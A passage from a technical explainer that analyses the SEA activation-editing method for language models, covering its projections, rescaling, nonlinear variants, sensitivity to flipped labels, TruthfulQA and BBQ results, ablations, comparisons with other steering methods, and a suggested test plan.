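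The problem arises because SEA chooses its directions freely but rescales along the fixed coordinate axes. Rescaling the whole vector by a single factor would avoid this. In this example the factor would be 0.80, which preserves the total length over the two tokens and leaves no component along *u*. Qiu and colleagues don't report this version. They compare their rescaling only with a plain average of the two projections, which did worse.

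### Rescaling during generation

The sums in the rescaling formula cover the whole text, which works when the model scores a finished answer. Later tokens then influence the edits to earlier ones, which a language model normally prevents, but in a long text each token's influence is small. When the model is generating text, the later tokens don't exist yet, and the software usually stores its results for earlier tokens and passes only the newest one through the layers.

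If the sums cover just that one token, the formula becomes

$$\hat z_j = s_j\,\frac{|z_j|}{|s_j|} = \pm|z_j| ,$$

so every coordinate gets its old size back and only its sign can change. Both tokens in the example would come out exactly as they went in. A token (4, 1, −3) would become (4, −1, −3), because its component along *t* is negative and the edit gives the last two coordinates the same sign.

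The model processes the prompt in one pass, so the prompt would still get the full edit, but the edit to the answer would be much weaker and stranger. In the README of their code, Qiu and colleagues call the rescaling "l2_norm" and don't specify which tokens it covers during generation. Anyone using SEA to generate text should check which tokens are covered first. A safe solution is to compute the rescaling factors once on sample texts and keep them fixed.

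### What the two projections add up to

The worked example suggests a simpler way to write the edit. Let $P_p$ be the projection onto the top directions of $\Omega_p$ and $P_d$ the projection onto the top directions of $\Omega_d$. SEA keeps what is left after removing the latter, which is $I - P_d$, so the sum in step 5 is

$$s = (I + P_p - P_d)\,z .$$

SEA therefore starts from the original activation, adds a second copy of the part in the preferred subspace and subtracts the part in the dispreferred one. When the two matrices have the same singular vectors, every direction falls into one of four groups:

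| Strong in $\Omega_p$ | Strong in $\Omega_d$ | Weight in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 |

Only $P_p$ keeps a direction that is strong in both matrices, and only $I - P_d$ keeps one that is weak in both. This is why Qiu and colleagues found that using either projection alone did worse than making no edit. With $I - P_d$ alone, the example loses *a*, which every answer needs. With $P_p$ alone, the model loses everything outside the top directions of $\Omega_p$, and there can be no more of these than there are pairs. In LLaMA-2-7B, an edit built from 25 pairs would reduce each MLP block's activations from 4,096 dimensions to at most 25.

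The weights of 0 and 2 are extremes. In practice the two subspaces will overlap at various angles. Two directions separated by an angle θ give weights of 1 + sin θ and 1 − sin θ. If *t* and *u* were only 10 degrees apart, the weights would be 1.17 and 0.83, so the edit would be mild.

Doubling has a risk that ProFS doesn't have. If the preferred answers share a nuisance feature, such as a more formal style, that shows up in $\Omega_p$ but not in $\Omega_d$, SEA amplifies it. Xenos and colleagues make the related criticism that methods like SEA find dominant directions without explicitly separating the target from nuisance variation.

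### What the neutral activations leave out

Both matrices contain the same neutral activations, and this limits what SEA can find. The difference between them is

$$\Omega_d - \Omega_p = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N n_i\,(d_i-p_i)^\top .$$

Suppose that every false answer lies three units further along some axis than its true partner, whatever the question. This is the easiest possible case for the difference of means, and ProFS would find the axis too, but SEA does nothing if the neutral activations average to zero, as Qiu and colleagues assume. Multiplying those activations by a constant difference and averaging also gives zero, so the two cross-covariance matrices are identical and the projections cancel.

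So SEA responds to differences that vary with the model's state at the end of the prompt, not to a difference that is the same for every prompt. For example, false answers might lie three units further along the axis for questions about health and three units less far for questions about history. Such an axis may hold useful information, but most people wouldn't call it a truthful direction. This could be one reason SEA stayed close to the unedited model in most of Xenos and colleagues' tests.

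If the neutral activations don't average to zero, the constant difference enters $\Omega_d$ only as a product with the average neutral activation. In the left singular vectors, this mostly strengthens the direction of that average, which is probably already among the top directions of both matrices.

### Nonlinear editing

Some behaviours don't lie along a direction at all. Suppose biased answers have a value of −2 or +2 on some coordinate and unbiased ones have 0. No linear projection can remove the bias and keep the rest. The nonlinear version of SEA first applies a function φ to every coordinate, then does the whole procedure on the transformed activations, and finally maps the result back with the inverse of φ. Qiu and colleagues try three functions:

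$$\varphi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2\alpha^2}\right), \qquad \varphi(z) = \tanh(z), \qquad \varphi(z) = \begin{cases} z & z\ge0\\ \alpha(e^z-1) & z<0.\end{cases}$$

The first is the squared-exponential function and the last is ELU. With α = 1, the squared-exponential function sends both −2 and +2 to 0.14 and sends 0 to 1, so the biased answers now lie on one side. But all three functions act on one coordinate at a time, so none of them would help if an answer were biased whenever two coordinates had the same sign.

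Mapping the edited values back to activations is the weak point, because tanh only produces values between −1 and 1 and the edit can push them out of that range. For example, tanh turns an activation of 0.55 into 0.5, and if the edit doubles that to 1, the exact inverse is infinite. Qiu and colleagues therefore cap the value just below 1. With a cap one millionth below 1, and before any rescaling, the original 0.55 would return as 7.25. ELU leaves positive values unchanged and distorts activations least of the three functions.

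The squared-exponential function has a more basic problem, because it loses the sign of its input. No inverse can tell whether 0.14 came from −2 or +2. The formula that Qiu and colleagues print as the inverse is

$$\hat\varphi^{-1}(y) = -2\alpha^2\log(\max\{y,\varepsilon\}),$$

where ε is a very small number that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. Substituting φ(*z*) for *y* gives $z^2$. Even with no edit in between, −2 would return as 4 and 0.5 as 0.25. The missing square root would give |*z*|, which at least has the right size.

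The README of the released code doesn't show whether this is only a misprint, because its example runs the linear version, with the feature function set to "None", and it doesn't document the inverses. The reported results may therefore come from $z^2$, |*z*| or something else, and a developer should check the function in the source code before using it. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the rescaling comes before or after mapping back. Rescaling afterward would correct the overall size of each coordinate but not the signs.

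Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping loses information because some edited values fall outside the valid range, and they blame this for the damage that nonlinear SEA does to other abilities. With the squared-exponential function, the loss is greater than they describe, because every negative coordinate loses its sign, edited or not. The model probably still works because they apply this version to only one to three of the last layers, and because the residual stream still carries everything the earlier blocks and the attention blocks added. A simple fix would be to store each coordinate's sign before the mapping and restore it afterwards.

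### Flipped labels

SEA doesn't share ProFS's immunity to flipped labels. A flip moves the activation of the dispreferred answer into $\Omega_p$ and that of the preferred answer into $\Omega_d$. If a random share *r* of the labels is wrong, the expected matrices are

$$\Omega_p' = (1-r)\,\Omega_p + r\,\Omega_d, \qquad \Omega_d' = (1-r)\,\Omega_d + r\,\Omega_p .$$

If a fraction *r* of the labels is flipped, the expected difference between the two cross-covariance matrices shrinks by the factor 1 − 2*r*, as DPO's first gradient does. At 50%, the two matrices are equal in expectation, so the projections cancel and leave no edit. When every label is flipped, SEA strengthens what it should remove. Qiu and colleagues tested this case by swapping the roles of the two matrices, and the model became less truthful than the unedited model.

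The example shows what happens in between. For simplicity, we assume each matrix's right singular vectors are also *a*, *t* and *u*, in the same order as its left ones, so the singular values mix in the same proportions as the matrices.

| Flipped labels | Singular values of $\Omega_p'$ on *a*, *t*, *u* | Edit with *K* = 99% | Edit with *K* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6, 3, 0.5 | Doubles *t*, removes *u* | Doubles *t*, removes *u* |
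| 20% | 6, 2.5, 1 | None | Doubles *t*, removes *u* |
| 40% | 6, 2, 1.5 | None | Doubles *t*, removes *u* |
| 50% | 6, 1.75, 1.75 | None | None |
| 100% | 6, 0.5, 3 | Removes *t*, doubles *u* | Removes *t*, doubles *u* |

With *K* = 99%, flipping a fifth of the labels leaves the edit with no effect. The flips put some of *u* into the preferred matrix, so *a* and *t* now account for only 97.7% of the squared total and the rule selects all three directions. The same happens in the other matrix, so the two projections cancel. Flipping just 10% of the labels is enough to cause this. With *K* = 90%, flipping 40% of the labels does not harm the edit, because *t* still ranks above *u* in $\Omega_p'$ and the projection does not depend on the size of the gap between them.

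So a lower *K* can protect SEA from a moderate number of random flips, but the protection ends abruptly. With *K* = 90%, flipping 49% of the labels leaves the full edit in place, while flipping 51% reverses it at full strength. The transition would be less sharp with real activations, because they have thousands of directions and the pairs differ. Finding out how much *K* matters there would take an experiment that flips labels under SEA, and nobody seems to have published one.

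Robustness to flipped labels therefore comes from decomposing pair differences without centring them, and other methods that apply SVD to preference data may lack it. SEA's dependence on the labels also lets it treat the two answers differently, which a developer needs when the preferred answers have good qualities of their own.

### Choosing *K*, *L* and the number of pairs

Qiu and colleagues used these settings for LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, which has 32 layers:

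| Target | Feature function | Pairs | *K* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, best score | None | 2,000 | 99.8% | 21 |
| Truthfulness, faster version | None | 1,000 | 99% | 4 |
| Fairness | None | 1,000 | 99.9% | 3 |
| Fairness | Squared-exponential or tanh | 1,000 | 99.99% | 2 |
| Fairness | ELU | 1,000 | 99.99% | 6 |

(The appendix states that the truthfulness pairs came from the bias dataset BBQ. The main text names HaluEval instead, and a file name in the released code agrees with it.)

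The edit can only work within a limited range of *K*, so values that look extreme can be necessary. If *K* is too low, both matrices contribute only their shared top directions, which cancel. This is likely when the activations don't average to zero, because their average then dominates both matrices, and the published procedure has no centring step to remove it. If the singular value of *a* in the example is raised from 6 to 60, *a* alone accounts for 99.7% of the squared total. *K* = 99% then selects only *a* and the edit does nothing, while *K* = 99.8% gives the same edit as before. The squared-exponential function makes this problem worse because its values are all positive and average well above zero, which may be why its best *K* is even higher.

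If *K* is too high, the edit disappears again. Every column of $\Omega_p$ and $\Omega_d$ is a weighted sum of the same neutral activations. When there are fewer pairs than dimensions, keeping all the nonzero directions therefore normally gives both matrices the same subspace, the span of those activations, so the projections cancel. When Qiu and colleagues varied *K* from 95% to 99.99% for truthfulness, the scores peaked at around 99.5% and then fell. They attribute the fall to noise from the less important directions, but the cancellation may also be a cause.

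One can check for both problems before running any benchmark. The number

$$\lVert P_p - P_d\rVert_F^2 = k_p + k_d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(P_pP_d)$$

measures how much the two subspaces differ, where $k_p$ and $k_d$ are the numbers of top directions. It is 2 in the example, for *t* and *u*, and if it is close to zero the edit will do almost nothing. A large value isn't proof of a good edit, since noise also makes the subspaces differ. To see how much is noise, flip a random half of the labels, decompose the matrices again and compare. If the value barely changes, most of the edit has little to do with the preference.

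A developer who centres the activations should look for a new *K*, because the old values partly reflect the size of the average. The developer also has to subtract the average from each activation before the projection and add it back afterwards.

Judging by the settings, it seems reasonable to start with the last three or four layers for *L* and add more only if the behaviour improves. The best fairness settings for the five other models (LLaMA-2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters, two Gemma models and Mistral 7B) all use between one and three layers. They use the squared-exponential feature function for three of these models, tanh for LLaMA-2-70B and ELU for the smaller Gemma.

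Qiu and colleagues also propose a measure called the signature for how much information about the behaviour each layer holds. It is the sum of the singular values of the cross-covariance between the activations and the labels. In most of their models the signature is highest in the last layers, but in Gemma it is high in the first layers too. For activations centred on their common mean, the signature equals the length of the difference of means divided by $2\sqrt2$. Without centring, it largely reflects the size of the average activation, so it is better to centre first. The signature also measures the constant difference that SEA mostly ignores, so it may be a poor guide to where SEA will work.

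Qiu and colleagues saw a visible effect with 25 pairs, and more pairs generally helped, up to the 2,000 they tried. Because SEA depends on the labels, a few hundred carefully checked pairs may work better than a few thousand carelessly labeled ones.

Settings don't transfer safely to a new task. Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSteer*, a paper on steering models away from harmful content, used the squared-exponential version of SEA with *K* = 99.99% as a baseline on Llama-2-7B-chat. The helpfulness score fell from 3.10 to 2.71 on prompts about child abuse and from 3.29 to 2.77 on hate speech. They were promoting their own method, but Ziser also co-wrote the SEA paper, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood SEA. The model was already fairly safe, so SEA could make it only a little safer, at the risk of making it much less useful.

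### Activation edit or weight edit

Building the projections is fast for either method. For 21 layers and 2,000 pairs, SEA took about two and a half minutes on one graphics card, while fine-tuning the same model with LoRA adapters on 2,000 examples took about 20 minutes. The practical differences come afterwards:

| | ProFS | SEA |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The MLP value matrices | The MLP outputs, as the model runs |
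| Extra time per answer | None | 4% for 4 layers, 21% for 21 layers |
| How to undo it | Restore the original weights | Skip the extra step |
| What users need | The edited model file | The projections and software that can apply them |
| Correct labels | Hardly needed | Needed |

(The times for SEA are from LLaMA-2-Chat-7B on TruthfulQA questions.)

SEA is the better choice for experiments, because a developer can switch it on for one request and off for the next, or keep separate projections for different purposes. ProFS is better for distributing a model, because the recipient needs no special software and can't switch the edit off by skipping a step, as they could with SEA.

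Both edits require access to the model's internals, so customers who reach a model only through a text interface cannot use them. Xenos and colleagues state the same limit for their steering method. The company running the model could apply either edit.

SEA also uses more memory than necessary. Two projection matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers for each of 21 layers come to about 700 million numbers, a tenth of the model's size. Since both projections are linear, a developer can combine them in advance and store the single matrix $I + P_p - P_d$, which halves the memory. When there are only a few dozen top directions, storing those directions and computing the two corrections from them takes even less memory.

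The linear version could even become a weight edit. It acts on the output of the MLP block, which apart from the bias is the value matrix *W* times the activations of the block's neurons. Multiplying *W* and the bias by $I + P_p - P_d$ has exactly the same effect as steps 4 and 5. Only the rescaling depends on the text. With fixed factors $c_j$, estimated from sample texts and placed on the diagonal of a matrix *C*, the new value matrix is

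$$W' = C\,(I + P_p - P_d)\,W .$$

In the example, the factors would be 1, 0.5 and 0.67. This version would add no time per token and would avoid the problem with rescaling one token at a time. It would differ from ProFS only in its choice of subspaces, the added preferred part and the factors. Qiu and colleagues don't report it. The nonlinear edit can't be folded into the weights this way, because φ and its inverse have to act on each new activation.

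## Testing the activation edit on truthfulness and bias

Qiu and colleagues tested SEA on six open models. Four are from 2023 (Mistral 7B and LLaMA-2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), and two are Gemma models from 2024. Most of the detailed results are for LLaMA-2-Chat-7B.

For truthfulness, they built the projections from HaluEval pairs and tested the edited model on TruthfulQA. This makes the test harder, because the false answers in HaluEval are a language model's hallucinations, while those in TruthfulQA are popular misconceptions. But they chose *K* and the number of layers by two-fold cross-validation on TruthfulQA, so these settings depended on the test benchmark.

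The bias test used 5,246 held-out BBQ questions, and the rest were used to build and tune the projections. This test is easier because many BBQ questions come from the same templates, so a random split puts near-copies on both sides.

### Truthfulness in two formats

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, such as where fortune cookies originated. It can be run in two formats. In multiple choice, the model assigns a probability to each of several fixed answers. MC1 is the percentage of questions on which the best answer gets the highest probability. MC2 is the share of the probability that goes to the true answers, averaged over all questions. In free generation, the model writes its own answer, and one trained classifier predicts whether it is true and another whether it is informative.

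| LLaMA-2-Chat-7B | MC1 | MC2 | True (%) | Informative (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.96 | 54.68 | 47.36 | 69.40 | 33.29 |
| SEA, 4 layers | 38.31 | 55.27 | 48.96 | 70.38 | 35.25 |
| SEA, 21 layers | 39.41 | 57.15 | 50.67 | 68.05 | 33.66 |
| LoRA fine-tuning, 1,000 examples | 35.74 | 54.61 | 48.59 | 91.06 | 42.59 |
| ITI | 37.01 | 54.66 | – | – | – |
| DoLa | 32.97 | 60.84 | – | – | – |
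| ICD | 37.87 | 57.77 | – | – | – |

(ITI shifts the activations of selected attention heads. DoLa contrasts the predictions of different layers, and ICD contrasts the model's predictions with those it makes when a prompt tells it to hallucinate.)

SEA has the highest MC1 score. Its gain of 2.45 points is 20 more correct answers out of 817 questions, and is statistically significant in a paired test. DoLa and ICD score higher than SEA on MC2. The two scores can differ because MC1 depends only on the top answer. If two true answers each have 30% of the probability and one false answer has 40%, the model fails the question on MC1 but scores 60% on MC2.

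The free-generation results are much less impressive. With 21 layers edited, the model gave 27 more true answers than before but only 3 more that were both true and informative. This can happen because the prompt instructs the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain, and the truthfulness classifier accepts that reply as true. Editing only four layers increased the number of true and informative answers by 16, although its MC1 was lower than that of the 21-layer edit.

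LoRA fine-tuning beat both SEA settings on the joint score by a wide margin. Its answers were true about as often as the unedited model's but informative far more often, probably because training on factual answers taught the model to answer instead of declining. Sampling helped even more. When Qiu and colleagues kept the best of three answers to each question, the joint score was 50.31% for the unedited model and 51.30% for SEA with 21 layers. (Someone has to pick the best answer, though, and a deployed model may have no reliable way to do so.)

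The two formats can disagree because multiple choice only ranks prewritten answers. Suppose the model gives the best listed answer a probability of 0.02, a false listed answer 0.03 and the unlisted reply "I have no comment" 0.2. If an edit raises the first to 0.04, the question counts as correct on MC1, but the model's most likely reply in free generation is still "I have no comment". SEA's rescaling step may also contribute by weakening the edit during generation. The May 2024 preprint by Qiu and colleagues included only the multiple-choice scores, and the published version added the free-generation results.

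LLaMA-2-Chat-7B also gained the most from linear SEA of the six models. On the other five, linear SEA raised MC1 by 0.1 to 0.8 points, or roughly one to seven questions. MC2 fell by 0.1 points on the two larger LLaMA models.

### What improved on BBQ

Each BBQ question in this test has three possible answers, two that name a person or group and one that is some form of "unknown". The context always settles the question, so "unknown" is always wrong. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The fourth column below is the accuracy among answers that name someone, calculated from the two columns before it. For questions whose correct answer contradicts a stereotype, the last column gives the share on which the model chose the stereotyped answer.

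| LLaMA-2-Chat-7B | Accuracy (%) | "Unknown" (%) | Accuracy when naming someone (%) | Stereotyped answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 43.02 | 19.6 | 53.5 | 52.0 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 44.72 | 27.0 | 61.3 | 40.4 |
| SEA, linear | 43.80 | 18.5 | 53.7 | 51.9 |
| SEA, ELU | 46.57 | 14.3 | 54.3 | 52.6 |
| SEA, tanh | 48.06 | 11.3 | 54.2 | 51.8 |
| SEA, squared-exponential | 56.17 | 8.1 | 61.1 | 42.6 |

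Linear SEA had almost no effect. The tanh and ELU versions raised accuracy almost entirely by making the model say "unknown" less often. When it named someone, it was hardly more accurate than before. Only the squared-exponential version clearly made the model better at choosing the right person. Of its 13-point gain, about 6 points came from answering more often and 7 from choosing better. LoRA fine-tuning improved the choice just as much, but its overall accuracy stayed low because the model said "unknown" more often.

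Qiu and colleagues didn't test BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the context doesn't give enough information to answer and "unknown" is correct. An edit that makes the model more likely to name someone could easily lower accuracy on those questions, and naming someone without evidence is the kind of bias BBQ was designed to detect. They prompt the model to treat groups equally and to choose the unknown option when information is missing, which may explain why the unedited model overuses that option.

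The gains also varied by type of bias. For questions combining race and social class, the squared-exponential version raised accuracy from 46% to 63%. For gender identity, accuracy rose from 8% to 29%, which is still worse than guessing, and for disability it stayed at 53%. LoRA fine-tuning was more accurate in 5 of the 11 categories.

Nonlinear SEA also raised the accuracy of the larger LLaMA models, by 7.5 points for the 13B model and 12.2 points for the 70B model. The Gemma models gained 2.7 and 3.7 points. Mistral 7B answered 94.6% of the questions correctly without the edit and 95.7% with it. Since an unedited model of the same size and period scored this high, the large gains on LLaMA may partly reflect how badly those models handled the question format.

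A test on CrowS-Pairs, a separate dataset, gives better evidence that the nonlinear edit affects stereotyping itself. The test compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped versions and measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped one, so a neutral model would score 50%. The linear edit left the score unchanged, but the nonlinear edit, built from BBQ pairs, lowered it from 64.2% to 58.0%. Its effect varied by category, with the age score rising by two points and the race score falling past neutral, from 53% to 45%.

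### What the nonlinear edit costs

Qiu and colleagues ran the edited models on unrelated tasks as well:

| Score on | Unedited | SEA for truthfulness | Linear SEA for fairness | Nonlinear SEA for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 22.83 | 22.16 | 22.74 | 14.90 |
| HellaSwag | 57.78 | 57.08 | 57.78 | 51.93 |
| GSM8K | 22.44 | 22.67 | 21.91 | 20.92 |
| MathQA | 31.69 | 31.36 | 31.62 | 30.05 |
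| MMLU | 46.45 | 46.75 | 46.35 | 45.30 |

The linear edits do little harm to the model's other abilities, but the nonlinear edit lowered its score by 7.92 points on Natural Questions, where the model has to write short factual answers. That is about a third of its original score. The nonlinear edit also lowered the HellaSwag score by 5.85 points. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam and the most common check of this kind, fell by only 1.15 points, so a developer who looked at MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage. On LLaMA-2, the linear edit hardly reduces bias, while the nonlinear edit reduces it but makes the model noticeably worse at answering factual questions.

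Combining the two goals in one edit didn't work well. When the researchers computed one pair of projections from the merged truthfulness and fairness pairs, the linear version's MC1 was 36.84, slightly below the unedited model's. The nonlinear version kept most of its BBQ gain, at 54.44%, but raised MC1 by only 0.13 points.

### The ablations

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see how much that part matters. These are the results on TruthfulQA for LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, in order of MC1:

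| Version | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full SEA, 21 layers | 39.41 | 57.15 |
| Only the top three layers | 38.43 | 55.77 |
| Unedited model | 36.96 | 54.68 |
| Activations averaged over all tokens | 36.96 | 54.55 |
| Activation of a random token | 36.96 | 53.60 |
| Only the bottom three layers | 36.23 | 54.56 |
| Plain average of the two projections | 35.86 | 54.01 |
| Roles of the two matrices reversed | 35.13 | 53.38 |
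| Only the projection from dispreferred answers | 34.88 | 52.61 |
| Only the projection from preferred answers | 26.56 | 53.32 |

Using the preferred projection alone lowered MC1 by more than 10 points but MC2 by only 1.4 points, so a model can be damaged even when its MC2 is nearly normal.

Qiu and colleagues take the result for plain averaging as evidence that the rescaling step helps. But averaging the two projections gives half their sum, so it also halves most of the edited MLP blocks' output. A fairer ablation would use the sum without rescaling.

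The reversal test is the most informative. Reversing the roles produces an edit of much the same kind and size from the same texts, but the model answers 35 fewer questions correctly than with the normal edit. The labels therefore matter, and SEA doesn't help merely by disturbing the model. The two scores lie on either side of the unedited score and average 37.27. If the effect of the labels and the general damage from editing are additive, the labels account for about 2.1 points in each direction and the general damage is close to zero.

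The reversal test doesn't show which difference between the paired answers the labels reflect. If HaluEval's factual answers are shorter or more cautious than its hallucinated ones, an edit towards caution could raise MC1 and its reverse could lower it. The free-generation results fit this explanation, since they include more answers that are true but uninformative. A second set of pairs, matched for length and caution, could test this.

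The two texts in each pair share a prompt, which explains the result for averaged activations. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the prompt tokens have the same activations in both texts. The prompts in these data are much longer than the answers, so averaging over all tokens makes the two cross-covariance matrices nearly identical, and the projections mostly cancel.

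The layer results agree with the signature, which is highest in the last layers of LLaMA-2-Chat-7B. Editing the top three layers gave 60% of the full MC1 gain, while editing the bottom three lowered the score. Gemma would be a better test because its first layers also have a high signature, so editing them should help if the signature is a good guide. Qiu and colleagues ran the comparison only on LLaMA.

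The gains in MC1 and BBQ accuracy from only 25 pairs are encouraging but tentative. Half a point on MC1 is only four questions, and the researchers don't report how much the score varies between random sets of 25 pairs.

### Later comparisons

Xenos and colleagues used SEA as a baseline for their steering method, CCS, on three newer models. For the emotion test, they prompt the models for neutral pieces of writing, such as a story about sorting laundry, and a language model rates how strongly the text expresses a target emotion. The personality test is similar. They score TruthfulQA by multiplying the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones.

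| Score from 0 to 100 | Unsteered | SEA | Difference of means | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, Llama-3.1-8B | 16.5 | 17.7 | 58.6 | 74.3 |
| Emotion, Qwen3-8B | 19.7 | 20.9 | 61.9 | 66.3 |
| Emotion, Gemma-2-9B | 23.2 | 24.8 | 78.9 | 76.7 |
| Personality, Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| Personality, Qwen3-8B | 67.7 | 68.3 | 77.2 | 85.8 |
| Personality, Gemma-2-9B | 60.7 | 61.7 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
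| TruthfulQA, Gemma-2-9B | 79.5 | 79.7 | 84.8 | 71.9 |

SEA hardly changed the models. Its sample outputs for a maths question and a personality question match the unsteered model's word for word. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, the share of SEA's replies that were both fluent and on the target concept fell from 2% at the start to 0% by the end, while the unsteered model's share stayed at 2%.

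The set-up probably put SEA at a disadvantage. Xenos and colleagues edited the residual stream at one fixed layer (15 in Llama and 21 in the other two models), whereas Qiu and colleagues edited MLP outputs in the last layers. The CCS paper also describes averaging activations over all tokens. If that applied to SEA, it was the version that had no effect on MC1 in the original ablation. The appendix describes tuning a strength for SEA, which mixes the edited activation with the original, but doesn't mention tuning *K*, and a poor choice of *K* can make the two projections cancel. On AxBench with Qwen3-8B, the selected strength was 0.1, the weakest nonzero setting, for 23 of the 50 concepts, as one would expect if the edit made no difference at any strength.

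SEA might have done poorly on the emotion test even with better settings, because linear SEA can only strengthen or weaken what an activation already contains. If a neutral story's activation has no component along an anger direction, doubling that component still gives zero. The difference of means adds the direction regardless, so it is better at introducing something new. SEA is better suited to changing behaviour the model already shows, such as falsehoods on TruthfulQA. The Gemma result on TruthfulQA is therefore more relevant to SEA's intended use, but SEA gained only 0.2 points there, while the difference of means gained 5.3.

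*REAL* (2025) includes a comparison with similar results. Both the linear and squared-exponential versions of SEA scored below CAD, which changes how the model picks tokens, and SPARE, which steers with sparse autoencoder features, on all four measures. ActAdd, which adds a simple steering vector, beat linear SEA on all four and squared-exponential SEA on three. *IDEEA* (2026) also uses SEA as a baseline, on six open models, and describes it as replacing the residual stream. Researchers who compare SEA with newer methods may therefore be testing something different from the original, and they should state which activations they edit.

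For comparison, *LinEAS* (2025) reports gains of up to almost 5 points on MC1 and 7 on MC2 for two other activation edits with 1,024 samples. Those edits were fitted on one half of TruthfulQA and tested on the other, which is easier than transferring from HaluEval.

### A minimal test plan

A developer who wants to know whether an activation edit works on a particular model could start with these runs:

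| Run | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Unedited model with a plain prompt | What is the baseline? |
| Unedited model with an instruction to be truthful or fair | Would a sentence in the prompt be enough? |
| Difference of means, added at the same layers | Does the decomposition improve on a simple average? |
| The edit, from three different samples of pairs | How large and how stable is the effect? |
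| The edit with preferred and dispreferred reversed | Does the effect depend on the labels? |
| The edit with a random half of the labels flipped | How much would a meaningless projection change? |

Flipping half the labels is a better control for SEA than drawing random directions, because it keeps the texts and their strongest shared directions and removes only the information about which answer is better.

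Each run should include both free generation and multiple choice. The developer should report the shares of answers that are true, informative, and both, and have people check some of the classifier's judgements. The bias test needs both ambiguous and answerable questions, and all the questions from one template should go on the same side of the split. The developer should choose *K* and the layers using questions that aren't in the final test.

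The capability checks should include MMLU and at least one task where the model writes its own answers, such as Natural Questions, because steering a model towards truthfulness can reduce its other capabilities. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), the steering method ActAdd raised Llama-3-8B's combined truthfulness and informativeness score from 46.2 to 59.1, but MMLU fell from 64.7% to 46.6%. Sun and colleagues found that, with three steering methods, accuracy on common-sense, coding and maths questions fell rapidly as truthfulness rose.

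If an edit changes one answer in ten from right to wrong or wrong to right, the standard error of the difference on TruthfulQA's 817 questions is about 1.1 percentage points. A gain of less than about 2 points could therefore easily be chance and shouldn't count as success. The tests are quick to run on a small model. On one graphics card, LLaMA-2-Chat-7B with SEA took about 10 minutes for TruthfulQA and 20 for the BBQ test questions.
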